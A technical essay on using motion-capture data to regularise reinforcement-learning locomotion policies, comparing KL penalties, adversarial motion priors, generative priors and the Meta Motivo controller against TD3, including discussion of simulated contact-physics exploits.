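The calculation does not depend on why the odd gait earns 1.2. The gait might be an exploit, in which the humanoid drives its feet into the floor until an error in the contact physics throws it forward. It might also be a discovery, a faster way to move that the recorded people had not thought of. Motion data from high jumpers in 1960 would have contained almost no backward flops, and Dick Fosbury won Olympic gold with one in 1968. If an exploit and a discovery are equally rare and earn the same return, any α that admits one also admits the other.

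*ARMOR* (2026) likewise reports that holding a language model very close to its reference policy "indiscriminately suppresses both harmful degradation and beneficial exploration". Keeping the divergence small limits how often rare behaviour can occur, and the limit is the same for harmful and useful behaviour.

The penalty can separate the discovery from the exploit when the exploit is much rarer. Suppose the discovery has probability 0.001, because it recombines familiar movements, and the exploit has probability 0.000000001, because it looks like nothing a person does. If both return 1.2, the discovery beats forward running when α is below 0.029, and the exploit does so only when α is below 0.0097. Between those values, only the discovery beats forward running. This is the best case for the penalty as protection against reward hacking, but it depends on the motion prior assigning sensible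 probabilities to movements that were never recorded. A finite set of recordings provides little evidence about whether such a movement has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### The direction of the divergence

The penalty so far has been the reverse KL divergence, KL(policy‖data). Forward KL, KL(data‖policy), averages over the recorded movements instead. *TMPO* (2026) explains that forward KL becomes infinite if the policy never produces one of those movements, while reverse KL can stay finite.

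When a policy learns by imitation with no task reward, the direction of the KL divergence can determine whether the policy is safe. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of demonstrations that avoid a tree by turning left half the time and right half the time. A Gaussian policy cannot represent the two turns separately. Forward KL favours a broad distribution that covers both turns and the space between them, so the learner often hits the tree. Reverse KL favours picking one side. Ke and colleagues argue that copying one good solution is enough for many tasks, but it is not enough if the designer wanted the other solution.

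These intuitions do not carry over directly when the divergence is only a penalty on top of a reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty has a different optimum, which need not cover all the good behaviours. The optimum follows from setting the derivative of the objective to zero:

q(τ) = α p(τ) / (λ − R(τ))

where λ is a constant, larger than any return, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal returns again reproduce the data's frequencies, so the designer who wanted backward running still gets it 5 per cent of the time. The odd gait does far better, however. At α = 0.1 it takes 50 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.7 per cent under reverse KL, and it overtakes forward running at any α below about 0.105.

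Forward KL mainly penalises neglect of recorded behaviour and hardly penalises novelty itself. When α is well below the gain of 0.2, the odd gait's share of episodes is roughly 1 − α/0.2, however rare the gait was in the data. The familiar gaits make up the rest, which is still about 5 per cent at α = 0.01, whereas reverse KL nearly eliminates them. Reverse KL is therefore better for discouraging strange movement, and forward KL for preserving variety.

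### Movements missing from the data

Reverse KL is infinite for a policy that uses any movement absent from the data, so the optimal policy never uses one, whatever α is and however high the return. If p covered only the recorded movements, this would forbid almost everything, because no body repeats a movement exactly. In practice, p comes from a model that spreads some probability around the recordings, and how it does so determines the penalty for a new movement.

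A model that spreads probability too narrowly can harm training even near the data. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a reference policy whose average action achieved 60 per cent of the best performance. The experiment kept that average fixed and reduced only the variance around it. As the variance approached zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, training became unstable and returns fell.

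Other divergences stay finite, so they penalise movements missing from the data without forbidding them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The penalty for an unrecorded gait is therefore at most 0.69α. If that gait earns a return of 1.2 and the recorded movement earns 1.0, switching to it entirely is better than reproducing the data whenever α is below about 0.29. Ke and colleagues show that GAIL, an imitation method that trains a discriminator against the policy, minimises this divergence.

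### Poses, transitions and whole trajectories

The derivation compared whole trajectories, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a ten-second whole-body movement, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Practical methods therefore compare shorter pieces.

A penalty on single poses is the weakest test of whether movement is familiar. It cannot distinguish a clip of forward walking from the same clip played in reverse, because both contain exactly the same poses. A penalty on transitions (pairs of successive poses) or on states that include velocities can. But a sequence of typical transitions can still be untypical as a whole. If half the recorded people walk for an entire clip and the other half dance, a policy that switches between walking and dancing every few seconds does not match any full clip, even though most of its short segments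 match the data.

Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between whole trajectories is at least as large as the divergence between the average frequencies of state-action pairs. Matching these frequencies is necessary but not sufficient for matching whole trajectories.

Matching the states that a demonstrator visits can be very useful. *Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, copies the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, but small errors can carry the learner into states that nobody demonstrated. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) compares it with methods that also match how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state, and finds that this matching contributes most to their better performance. The paper also reports training simulated arms to push objects using only hand-specified distributions of states, with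 no reward or demonstrations. Motion capture contains states but no actions, so state matching also suits it best.

Tirinzoni and colleagues use reverse KL over states paired with a code for the overall behaviour. Their method assigns a code to each clip, and each code also selects a policy, so dance poses count as typical for a dancing policy but not for a walking one. They note that without the codes, a collection of policies could cover the right states overall while none of them reproduced any particular clip. When they removed the codes from the discriminator, the humanoid became worse at following recorded motions but did about equally well on tasks with a reward.

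For shorter pieces of motion, the formula for q* is only approximate. It would give the ideal frequency of each state if the policy could choose those frequencies freely, but a body has to pass through intermediate states to get from one posture to another. The scale of the penalty also depends on the length of the piece. If frames were independent, a divergence of 0.04 per frame would add up to 12 over a 300-frame episode. Real frames depend heavily on one another, so the true figure would differ, but an α tuned for single frames can be far too strong for whole trajectories.

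## How motion data is turned into a training signal

Nobody can compute the KL penalty exactly for a whole humanoid, so practical methods replace it with a style reward, which the policy receives at every time step for moving like the recorded people. Motion tracking compares the body with one frame of one clip. Adversarial motion priors use a network trained to distinguish recorded movement from the policy's. Generative priors use a model that can produce new movement similar to the recordings. The choice of method affects how much task reward a policy must gain by abandoning a recorded habit to make up for the style reward it loses.

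### Motion tracking

In motion tracking, the designer picks a clip, and the policy earns reward for being in the clip's pose at the clip's time. Peng and colleagues used this reward in 2018:

imitation reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.10 × joint speeds + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × centre of mass

Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows. The pose term is exp(−2 × the sum of squared joint-angle errors), with angles in radians. One joint off by 0.5 radians (29 degrees) lowers it to 0.61, and ten joints each off by 0.2 radians lower it to 0.45. The policy also receives a phase, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the current position in the clip. The total reward is a weighted sum of the imitation reward and a reward for the task, such as walking in a given direction or hitting a target.

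The humanoid reproduced the recordings closely, earning 98.5 per cent of the maximum imitation return for walking and 73 per cent for a backflip when it had no other task. But tracking requires the policy to copy a single clip, including the performer's timing, stride and arm swing, whether or not the designer cares about them, and the clip has to suit the task. Peng and colleagues loosened this constraint by scoring the policy against several clips and keeping the highest score, which lets the policy switch between them. With a large and varied collection, someone still has to build a system that selects the right clip at each moment.

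### Adversarial motion priors

*AMP* (2021), a paper on character animation, removed the need to select a clip. Its adversarial motion prior is a discriminator that trains alongside the policy. Escontrela and colleagues used the same method for their robot dog. The discriminator D takes two successive states and returns a number. Its training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the average of (D − 1)² over recorded transitions
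- the average of (D + 1)² over the policy's transitions
- (w/2) × the average of |∇D|² over recorded transitions

The first two terms push D toward 1 for recorded movement and toward −1 for the policy's. The last is a gradient penalty, where ∇D measures how quickly the output changes with the input and w is 10. Without it, a network trained on only a few seconds of data could return 1 for the recorded transitions and −1 for everything else, so a movement close to the recordings would receive no more reward than a wildly different one. The penalty keeps D fairly flat around the recordings, so movements close to them receive some reward. Escontrela and colleagues add that it makes training more stable and keeps the policy from overshooting the data.

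The discriminator's output then becomes a reward:

style reward = max[0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²]

The style reward is 1 when the discriminator's output D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. The policy trains on a weighted sum of the style reward and the task reward.

The reward for a movement depends on how often the policy uses it. Suppose a transition has probability p in the data and q under the policy. Without the gradient penalty, the loss is smallest when D = (p − q)/(p + q), which gives

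style reward = 1 − ( q / (p + q) )²

A policy that reproduces the data exactly earns a reward of 0.75 everywhere. In the imaginary running dataset, forward running has a frequency of 0.90, backward running 0.05 and an odd gait 0.001. A policy that always runs forward earns about 0.72, one that always runs backward earns 0.09, and one that always uses the odd gait earns 0.002. A gait that is absent from the data earns 0.

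This reward ranks movements in the same order as a KL penalty, but on a different scale. With KL, every tenfold drop in a movement's probability adds the same amount to the penalty, without limit. Here, a gait with a probability of one in a thousand gets almost no reward, so one with a probability of one in a billion can get hardly any less. An adversarial prior of this kind therefore cannot separate a rare discovery from a much rarer exploit. KL's ability to separate them was the strongest argument for using it to protect against reward hacking. A real discriminator is a smooth function fitted to samples, so it follows the formula only roughly. It may give some reward to an unrecorded movement, whether exploit or discovery, for resembling a recorded one.

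### What the discriminator receives

The style reward covers only the quantities that the discriminator receives, which in *AMP* are poses and velocities, not forces. Merel and colleagues found in 2017, using an earlier adversarial method, that giving the discriminator more information does not always help. A simple two-legged walker learned to imitate another policy equally well whether or not the discriminator received actions. A three-jointed arm also learned to imitate a two-jointed one when the discriminator received only the direction and distance from the hand to the target.

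Merel and colleagues trained their humanoid on less than 30 seconds of recorded walking. When the discriminator received every joint angle, the arms jerked unnaturally, which they traced to noise in the recordings and to differences between the performer's body and the simulated one. They replaced the joint angles with the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis, along with the body's speed and rotation, and the walk improved greatly. Choosing these features is a way to decide which aspects of human movement the policy should copy. In Tirinzoni and colleagues' system, Meta Motivo, the discriminator also receives the behaviour code.

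### The exchange rate between task and style

In a weighted sum, the weights fix how much task reward a given amount of style reward is worth. Escontrela and colleagues used

reward = 0.35 × task reward + 0.65 × style reward

With weights of 0.35 on task reward and 0.65 on style reward, a change in behaviour that lowers the style reward increases the total reward only if the task gain is more than 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, times the style loss. A policy that loses 0.1 of style reward at each step therefore has to gain more than about 0.19 of task reward per step.

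The style reward cannot fall below 0, so the penalty for leaving the data is finite. A policy that matches the data and then switches entirely to unrecorded movement loses at most 0.75 per step, and a task gain of 1.39 per step makes up for that loss. Under a reverse-KL penalty, no task gain could make up for the same switch.

Whether the style reward prevents an exploit depends on the range of the task reward as well as the weights. If the task reward also lies between 0 and 1, it can rise by at most 1, which offsets a style loss of no more than 0.54. An exploit that cuts the style reward from 0.75 to 0 would then always lower the total reward. If the task reward has a wide range, the style reward gives much less protection. Heess and colleagues' humanoid, for example, earned one unit of reward for each metre per second of speed, up to 4. With these weights, an exploit that added 1.4 metres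 per second would offset the same drop in style reward.

### A robot dog with 4.5 seconds of data

Escontrela and colleagues compared an adversarial prior with a long list of hand-written penalties. They used 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, retargeted to the A1, a four-legged robot. Because the data came from a dog, the experiment is evidence about the method and not about human habits. The policy had to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning. Training covered about 4.2 years of simulated time and took 16 hours on one graphics processor.

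The table compares policies trained with the motion prior, with the thirteen hand-written style terms from Rudin and colleagues, and with no style reward. It shows the speeds the policies reached in simulation and their cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. A lower value means less energy used over the same distance.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed, prior | Speed, hand-written | Speed, task only | Cost, prior | Cost, hand-written | Cost, task only |
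|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The policy with no style reward followed the commands most accurately, by vibrating its legs against the ground at high speed to exploit inaccuracies in the simulated contact. Escontrela and colleagues judged this gait too violent to run on the real robot. This is one of the borderline cases between an underspecified and a misspecified reward. The vibrating gait scores highest on the task reward, but only by a small margin, and adding either kind of style reward was enough to reverse the ranking.

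With the prior, the dog was slightly slower than commanded at every speed. The trade-off between task and style reward may explain this. If the speed term has a weight of 1 within the task reward, being 0.09 metres per second too slow lowers the task reward by about 0.086. A style gain of less than 0.05 would offset that, so a policy that moves a little more like the recorded dog can be a little slow without losing total reward. With the hand-written terms, the dog was too fast by a similar amount, and the average error across the four speeds was 0.06 metres per second for both.

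The policy trained with the prior also used 21 to 32 per cent less energy over the same distance than the one trained with the hand-written terms. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that evolution made dogs efficient walkers and that the policy learned this efficiency from the recordings. On the real robot, the policy changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, although no reward term specified a change of gait. Their explanation for the energy savings is plausible, but the hand-written reward gave very little weight to torque, and tuning it for efficiency might have closed much of the gap.

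Here the designers wanted the habits in the data, because the German Shepherd had the gentle, efficient gait they needed and a real machine could perform it.

### Frozen generative priors

An adversarial prior has to be retrained with every new policy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, and Cheng and colleagues instead train a generative model on the motion data first, then freeze it. The model supplies a reference movement, and the policy earns reward for staying close to it, much as in motion tracking.

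Zhang and colleagues' model predicts the next pose from the current pose and the commanded speed. It learned from 16 minutes of people walking, turning, speeding up and standing still. The guidance reward has one term for joint angles and one for the positions of points such as the wrists and ankles. Each is at most 1, while the two task terms have weights of 3.0 and 2.5, so the task counts for much more than in the dog experiment. The reward still needs thirteen hand-written terms for smoothness, posture, foot contact and similar concerns, although Escontrela and colleagues had presented motion data as a substitute for such terms.

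Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the robot's joint angles and the data. Their policy scored 0.93, compared with 2.09 for the best adversarial baseline and 2.74 for their own method without the prior. With the prior, the policy earned 2.45 out of a possible 3 for following the commanded speed, compared with 2.48 without it, so matching the data more closely barely reduced speed tracking. The comparison with adversarial methods is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues' policy also receives the predicted pose as an input. The distance scores measure fidelity to the data, which is also what the guidance reward encourages.

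Cheng and colleagues use flow matching, a technique in which a network learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in a series of small steps. Their model learned from windows of ten frames, or 0.2 seconds. During policy training, the procedure at each control step is as follows. It takes the robot's last ten frames and mixes them with noise:

noisy window = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × robot's window

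The frozen model then removes the noise in four steps. The noise covers small peculiarities of the movement but leaves its broad shape, so the result is a movement similar to the robot's but closer to the data. This becomes the reference. The style reward is

style reward = exp( −κ × error / typical early error )

where the error is the average squared difference between the robot's window and the reference, the typical early error is its average over roughly the first 500 updates of the policy, and κ is 6 in one of the walking experiments. At the typical early error, the reward is only 0.002. At a tenth of that error it is 0.55.

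A frozen prior can be reused across tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on recorded running and used it for two tasks, reaching a goal and following steering commands. They measured the gap between the policy's poses and the data on a scale where two separate samples of the data score 1. With the frozen model, policies scored 5.4 on the first task and 4.0 on the second. Policies trained alongside their own discriminator matched the data more closely, scoring 1.9 and 2.2. But when they froze the discriminator from one task and reused it for the other, the scores rose to 316 and 253, worse than with no style reward. A discriminator learns to separate the data from one particular policy's movement, so its output for another policy's mistakes can be almost arbitrary.

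An explicit reference also lets the designer apply the prior to only part of the body. Cheng and colleagues trained policies to reach a goal in 14 walking styles. In one variant, they rewarded only the legs and feet for matching the reference. The distance from the data was 9 for the lower body but 735 for the upper body, compared with 17 when the reward covered the whole body. The robot reached all its goals in both cases. The task placed almost no constraint on the arms, and the motion data determined the movement of only the body parts that the style reward covered.

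Because the reference comes from the policy's own movement, it can lock in whatever the policy happened to do early in training. Cheng and colleagues' tennis data contained 285 forehands and 215 backhands, and the commands called for both equally. Yet most policies settled on the forehand when the mixture contained little noise, because the reference for a forehand was then a slightly better forehand. More noise weakened this preference. The preference was far stronger than the imbalance in the data, so neither the recordings nor the commands explain it.

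### Adding and multiplying

For walking, Cheng and colleagues multiply the task and style rewards instead of adding them. Apart from a factor for smooth actions, the reward is

task reward × ( β + (1 − β) × style reward )

The floor β, which is 0.3 in most of the walking tasks, keeps some of the task reward available even when the style reward is near zero, as it is early in training. The table compares this product with the weighted sum from the dog experiment for four imaginary policies.

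| Behaviour | Task reward | Style reward | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task, unlike the data | 1.0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Ignores the task, typical movement | 0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Half does the task, typical movement | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Does the task, fairly typical movement | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The sum gives the highest score to the policy that half does the task, while the product scores it below the policy that completes the task in a fairly typical way. Raising the task weight above about 0.41 would reverse the order of these two policies under the sum. But a sum, unlike the product, always gives some reward for typical movement that achieves nothing.

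Merel and colleagues may have run into this problem. They trained a humanoid to get up from the ground with an imitation reward plus a small reward for having its head at standing height. In many runs the humanoid learned to get up reliably, but in some of these it then repeatedly fell and got up again. The clips showed people getting up, so repeating that movement could keep the imitation reward high.

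Multiplying the task and style rewards, instead of adding them, also changes how much task reward a policy must gain to make up for lost style reward. With β at 0.3, losing all style reward cuts the total to 30 per cent of what it would be with perfect style, so the total rises only if the task reward becomes more than 3.3 times as large. A policy that already earns 0.4 on a task reward with a maximum of 1 can never gain that much, but one that earns 0.1 can. A policy can therefore increase its total by moving strangely when familiar movement fails at the task. In a sum, the required gain is the same number of points however well the policy is doing at the task.

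Multiplying the task and style rewards works poorly when the task reward is zero most of the time, because the product is then zero whatever the style reward is. In tennis, the reward for hitting the ball is available only within about a tenth of a second of contact. For tennis and for carrying boxes, Cheng and colleagues instead estimate the value of task, style and smoothness separately, put the three estimates on a common scale, and take a weighted sum. The weights then express relative importance regardless of each reward's units or frequency. A designer can also set the style weight to zero for particular gaits.

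### How motion data helps the search

Besides determining which of several behaviours scores best, motion data can help training find a good behaviour in the first place. Peng and colleagues began each training episode from a randomly chosen moment of the clip, a technique they call reference state initialization. If a humanoid learning a backflip always starts from standing, it has to discover the whole take-off before it can receive the reward for being upside down. Starting some episodes in mid-air allows it to learn the landing first. Peng and colleagues found the technique critical for acrobatic skills.

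Starting poses can influence style even without a style reward. Merel and colleagues trained two sets of policies on the same reward for moving forward, but started their episodes from different poses. The policies that started from random poses learned an extremely unnatural sideways skip, while those that started from motion-capture poses learned a gait that was still awkward but much closer to human running. The team called the effect "both dramatic and reliable", though they judged it by eye. Setting the style weight to zero therefore does not remove the data's influence if episodes still start from recorded poses.

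All of Cheng and colleagues' tennis policies began their episodes in poses from various phases of a stroke, but with the task reward alone they hit only 8 per cent of balls. With a general prior for tennis movement, they hit 7 per cent. A prior that also received the planned point and time of contact raised the figure to 81 per cent, because it rewarded the approach and backswing long before the ball arrived. An adversarial prior with the same information produced movements closer to the data but reached only 59 per cent, so a method that matches the data more closely can do worse at the task.

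*Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human knowledge* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) gives clearer evidence that human motion data helps with the search. The researchers trained a simulated Valkyrie, a humanoid robot, to walk at 0.5 metres per second with four kinds of neural network. They trained each network once on the task reward alone and once on an equal mixture of the task reward and a reward for tracking human joint angles and foot contacts. The highest possible task reward was 750.

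| Network | Task reward, task only | Task reward, with imitation | Push withstood, task only (N·s) | Push withstood, with imitation (N·s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, small | 567 | 596 | 470 | 280 |
| Plain, large | 463 | 599 | 550 | 290 |
| Tied to gait phase | 439 | 612 | 400 | 300 |
| Learned mixture | 541 | 652 | 420 | 280 |

Adding the imitation term raised the task reward for all four networks, although the task counted for only half of the total reward. Training on the task alone must therefore have got stuck at poorer policies. Yang and colleagues describe the typical result as a lopsided leap with one leg always in front. With imitation, the robot walked with even, alternating steps. Some of the improvement may be because both rewards contain a term for foot contact.

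The policies trained with imitation were worse at withstanding pushes. They fell after impulses of about 280 to 300 newton-seconds, while the others withstood 400 to 550. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of states a policy encounters when it stays close to the reference. They also found no significant link between imitation and energy use, so the robot dog's energy savings did not carry over to this humanoid. Neither version of the reward included resistance to pushes, and the policies trained without imitation acquired more of it by chance, along with the lopsided gait.

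## The Meta Motivo experiment

Tirinzoni and colleagues base their claim about underspecified rewards and "human-like biases" on a comparison of Meta Motivo with ordinary policies that each learned one task from scratch. Meta Motivo is a single network that learned from motion recordings without any of the rewards later used to test it. Raters who watched videos of both usually found Meta Motivo more human-like, although it earned much less reward.

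Meta Motivo is a behavioural foundation model, a controller that trains once on a wide range of movement and then carries out many tasks when prompted with a reward function, a pose to reach or a clip to follow. Its training algorithm is FB-CPR (Forward-Backward representations with Conditional-Policy Regularization). The forward-backward representations turn rewards into behaviour, and the regularisation brings in the motion data.

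### From a reward to a behaviour code

Ordinary reinforcement learning has to start again for every new reward, because it learns how valuable each action is under one particular reward. FB-CPR instead learns which states each policy leads to, and works out their value only when it receives a reward. For a given policy, let M(s′ | s, a) be the expected number of future visits to state s′ after the body takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of that action under any reward r is

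Q(s, a) = Σ M(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. M stays the same whatever the reward, so anyone who has M can evaluate the policy under a new reward by simple arithmetic.

A humanoid has far too many possible states for a table of M. FB-CPR approximates it with two networks that each output a list of 256 numbers:

M(s′ | s, a) ≈ [ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ] × ρ(s′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the experience gathered during training. The forward embedding F describes where an action leads, and the backward embedding B describes a state it might lead to. Training adjusts both networks so that the visits predicted from one state match the arrival in the next state plus the discounted visits predicted from there. The behaviour code z (a "latent vector" in the paper) is also a list of 256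 numbers. Each code selects one policy from a continuous family.

Putting the approximation into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = the average of r(s) × B(s)

The list z_r is the reward's code. During training, the policy for each code z learns to choose actions that make F(s, a, z) · z large, so the policy for z_r needs no further training once the reward is given.

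To compute the code for a new reward, the system draws 100,000 states from stored experience, scores each one with the reward and averages their backward embeddings, giving extra weight to high-scoring states. If the reward is 1 when the left hand is above the head and 0 otherwise, the code is an average of the backward embeddings of states with the left hand up. Scoring the states, computing the code and running a ten-second episode together take about 12 seconds. For a pose, the code is the backward embedding of that pose. For a clip, the system computes a new code at every step from the next few frames.

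If the code had unlimited numbers and the stored experience covered every state, this method would find the best policy for any reward. With 256 numbers, the code only approximates the reward, roughly by a least-squares fit that is most accurate for states common in the stored experience. This favours familiar behaviour even without the discriminator's influence. Many test rewards also penalise large control actions, but the code omits this penalty because the backward embedding depends only on states. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that they rely entirely on the regularised training to prevent rapid, unnatural movement.

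### The discriminator and the policy's objective

FB-CPR uses the motion data through a discriminator that takes a state and a code as input. For recorded movement, the code is the average backward embedding of a short piece of a motion clip, and for the policy's movement, it is the code used to select the policy.

The discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1. The ideal output is p/(p + q), where p is the probability of the state and code together in the data and q is their probability under the policies. The style reward is

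style reward = ln( D / (1 − D) )

which equals ln(p/q) for an ideal discriminator. Its average over the policy's own states is the reverse KL divergence with the sign changed, so maximising this reward minimises the divergence.

The style reward in FB-CPR has no lower limit, whereas the one in AMP cannot fall below 0. A state that is ten times as common under the policy as in the data has a style reward of −2.3, and one that is a thousand times as common has −6.9. FB-CPR can therefore, in principle, penalise a bizarre movement more heavily than a merely unusual one, though a trained discriminator follows the formula only roughly.

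The policy learns to choose actions that maximise

F(s, a, z) · z + α × S × Q_style(s, a, z)

The first term is the action's value for the task that the code represents. Q_style is the expected discounted sum of future style rewards, S is the average size of the first term in the current batch, and α is 0.01.

Even at a weight of 0.01, the style reward can have a large effect because it accumulates over time. The discount factor is 0.98, so a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 50. If every state is ten times as common under the policy as in the data, Q_style is about −115, and the weighted penalty is 1.15 times the typical size of the task term. A policy can visit unfamiliar states occasionally with little penalty, but it would need an unusually large gain in task value to stay in them.

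The mix of codes used in training is also weighted toward the data. Clips supply 60 per cent of the codes, states that the humanoid has visited supply 20 per cent, and the rest are random. When Tirinzoni and colleagues used only clip codes, scores on rewards fell and the humanoid became no better at following clips. With only random codes, it became much worse at both. Under the standard mixture, most of the policies selected by random codes moved in ways that had no close match in the dataset, so the controller was not simply replaying recordings.

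The regulariser acts only during training. When a user supplies a reward, the system computes a code and runs the corresponding policy. It does not weigh style against that reward, and the user has no α to adjust.

### The comparison with TD3

Tirinzoni and colleagues trained FB-CPR on 8,902 AMASS clips, about 29 hours of movement. The humanoid took 30 million actions over about 11.5 days of simulated time. They tested it on 45 rewards and 50 poses, with 38 of the poses taken from training clips and 12 from held-out clips. For comparison, they trained TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, separately on each reward and pose.

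For each task, 50 raters saw a video of each controller in random order, without being told which was which. They also received a picture of the target pose or a description such as "standing with left hand low (at hip height) and right hand high (above head)". They judged whether each controller had achieved the goal, and whether one, both or neither looked human-like. The TD3 video came from the best-scoring of three training runs.

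FB-CPR earned an average return of 152 out of a possible 300 on the 45 rewards, which is 61 per cent of the 250 that TD3 earned. But raters judged the two about equally successful. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4 per cent.

FB-CPR reached the target pose in 48 per cent of episodes, while TD3 did so in nearly all episodes. Tirinzoni and colleagues noticed that TD3 tended to reach the pose faster but with lower-quality movements. Raters found FB-CPR more human-like for 69 per cent of the poses, TD3 more human-like for 6 per cent, and the two equally good for 20 per cent.

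Raters preferred FB-CPR to TD3 most strongly on nine harder rewards that combined walking forward with holding the hands at given heights. The arm rewards alone favour standing still, so the team used weighted averages to balance the two demands. FB-CPR achieved 74 per cent of TD3's reward, but about 98 per cent of raters found it more natural.

The two controllers did not earn the same reward, so the raters' preference does not cleanly demonstrate that motion data breaks ties. By the 90 per cent margin used earlier to define near-optimal policies, FB-CPR is not near-optimal on most of these tasks. Underspecification alone therefore cannot explain the difference. Either the rewards were misspecified, scoring unnatural movement above natural movement, or FB-CPR was a weaker optimiser.

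FB-CPR earned less reward than TD3 at least partly because it was a weaker optimiser. When Tirinzoni and colleagues enlarged its network from 25 million to 288 million parameters and changed the architecture, it reached 72 per cent of TD3's reward with the same kind of regulariser. TD3 also has an advantage because it trains a separate policy for each reward, while FB-CPR has to handle every reward with one set of weights.

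The raters' success judgements suggest that some of the missing reward did not matter to people. Test episodes sometimes begin with the humanoid in a falling position. If one policy takes three seconds to get up and reach the right speed and another takes one, the slower policy scores 60 points lower out of 300, but a viewer may well count both as walking forward.

### Scores by type of task

FB-CPR's score relative to TD3 depends heavily on the kind of movement.

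| Type of task | Number of tasks | TD3 return | FB-CPR return | FB-CPR relative to TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 274 | 245 | 0.89 |
| Locomotion | 8 | 251 | 219 | 0.87 |
| Poses on the ground | 6 | 275 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Locomotion with the body low | 4 | 271 | 179 | 0.67 |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 267 | 153 | 0.57 |
| Crawling | 8 | 211 | 75 | 0.48 |
| Rotating | 6 | 252 | 108 | 0.40 |
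| Jumping | 1 | 91 | 35 | 0.38 |
| Handstand | 1 | 251 | 41 | 0.16 |

The scores are generally higher for movements that are more common in everyday recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that FB-CPR struggles with problems far from the motion data, especially those that involve moving on the ground.

FB-CPR's average across the eight crawling tasks hides a large difference between staying in place and moving. Four of the tasks reward holding a crawling posture in place, and on those FB-CPR earned between 0.70 and 1.32 times TD3's return, so it beat TD3 on at least one. The other four reward crawling at 2 metres per second, and on those it earned between 0.05 and 0.08 times TD3's return. TD3 found ways to move fast at that height, but FB-CPR hardly managed to.

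The arm tasks suggest that a narrow target, as well as a rare pose, could explain a low score. FB-CPR averaged 0.82 when each hand had to be low or high, but 0.37 when at least one wrist had to stay between 1.4 and 1.6 metres above the floor. The motion data may be responsible, because people hold a hand still at shoulder height less often than they let it hang. The middle band is also only 20 centimetres wide, whereas "high" means anything above 1.8 metres, and an approximate code is more likely to miss a narrow target.

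The handstand result probably comes from the policies' inability to reach or hold an upside-down posture reliably, not from a misread reward. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, those for running, walking, jumping, crawling and headstand rewards fell within clusters of clips showing the same kind of activity, so the system could apparently identify an upside-down posture as the goal.

### Rewards that were deliberately vague

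Tirinzoni and colleagues also wrote rewards that copy the way a person might casually describe a task. Their reward for running was

reward = 1 if v² > 2, and 0 otherwise

where v is the horizontal speed of the pelvis. This condition holds at any speed above about 1.4 metres per second, the pace of a brisk walk. The reward does not specify a direction or a gait, or even require the humanoid to run.

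For "walking with left hand up", the reward was 1 when v² was between 1 and 1.5 and the left wrist was more than 1.2 metres above the floor, and 0 otherwise. For "standing with right foot up", the reward was exp(−v) when the body was upright, the head was above 1.4 metres and the right ankle was above a height β. The team tried β at 0.5 and 1.2 metres.

TD3 produced what the paper calls "completely unnatural behaviors". FB-CPR walked with its left hand raised and stood on one leg. For the running reward, it ran straight forward, although the reward did not specify that direction. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute this to the data, since most running clips in the dataset probably show people running forward.

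In both versions of the foot task, different poses earn exactly the same reward, and a regulariser should break such ties. A foot held at 1.2 metres also satisfies the reward for 0.5 metres, so one pose would be enough for both, but FB-CPR raised the foot higher for the higher threshold. The paper describes this as finding the "simplest" policy. A preference for familiar human poses also explains it, because people seldom stand with an ankle at chest height.

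These defaults happen to match what most people would mean. A designer who asks for running normally wants forward running, and one who asks for a raised foot does not usually want a vertical split. A designer who wanted backward running would have to specify the direction in the reward. This works fairly well, since FB-CPR achieved 88 per cent of TD3's return on the test reward for moving backward at 2 metres per second.

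The results for the vague rewards show what can happen but not how often, because the paper presents them as sequences of frames, with no ratings or success rates. They also do not show at which stage the motion data influenced the outcome. The discriminator may have made forward running the easiest fast movement to learn. The way the code is calculated could also favour forward running, because the code is an average over stored states that satisfy the reward. If most of the stored fast states come from forward runs, the code will represent forward running.

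### Testing the explanation

The raters' judgements leave little doubt that people find the movement TD3 learns from these rewards unnatural, and that FB-CPR's movement looks more human. It is harder to establish that the regulariser caused the difference, because FB-CPR learned thousands of behaviours in one network, while each TD3 policy learned a single task. FB-CPR also derives its behaviour from an approximate code, which blurs the reward and might make it harder to exploit. Choosing the best-scoring TD3 run may also have mattered, if the runs with the most reward had the strangest movement.

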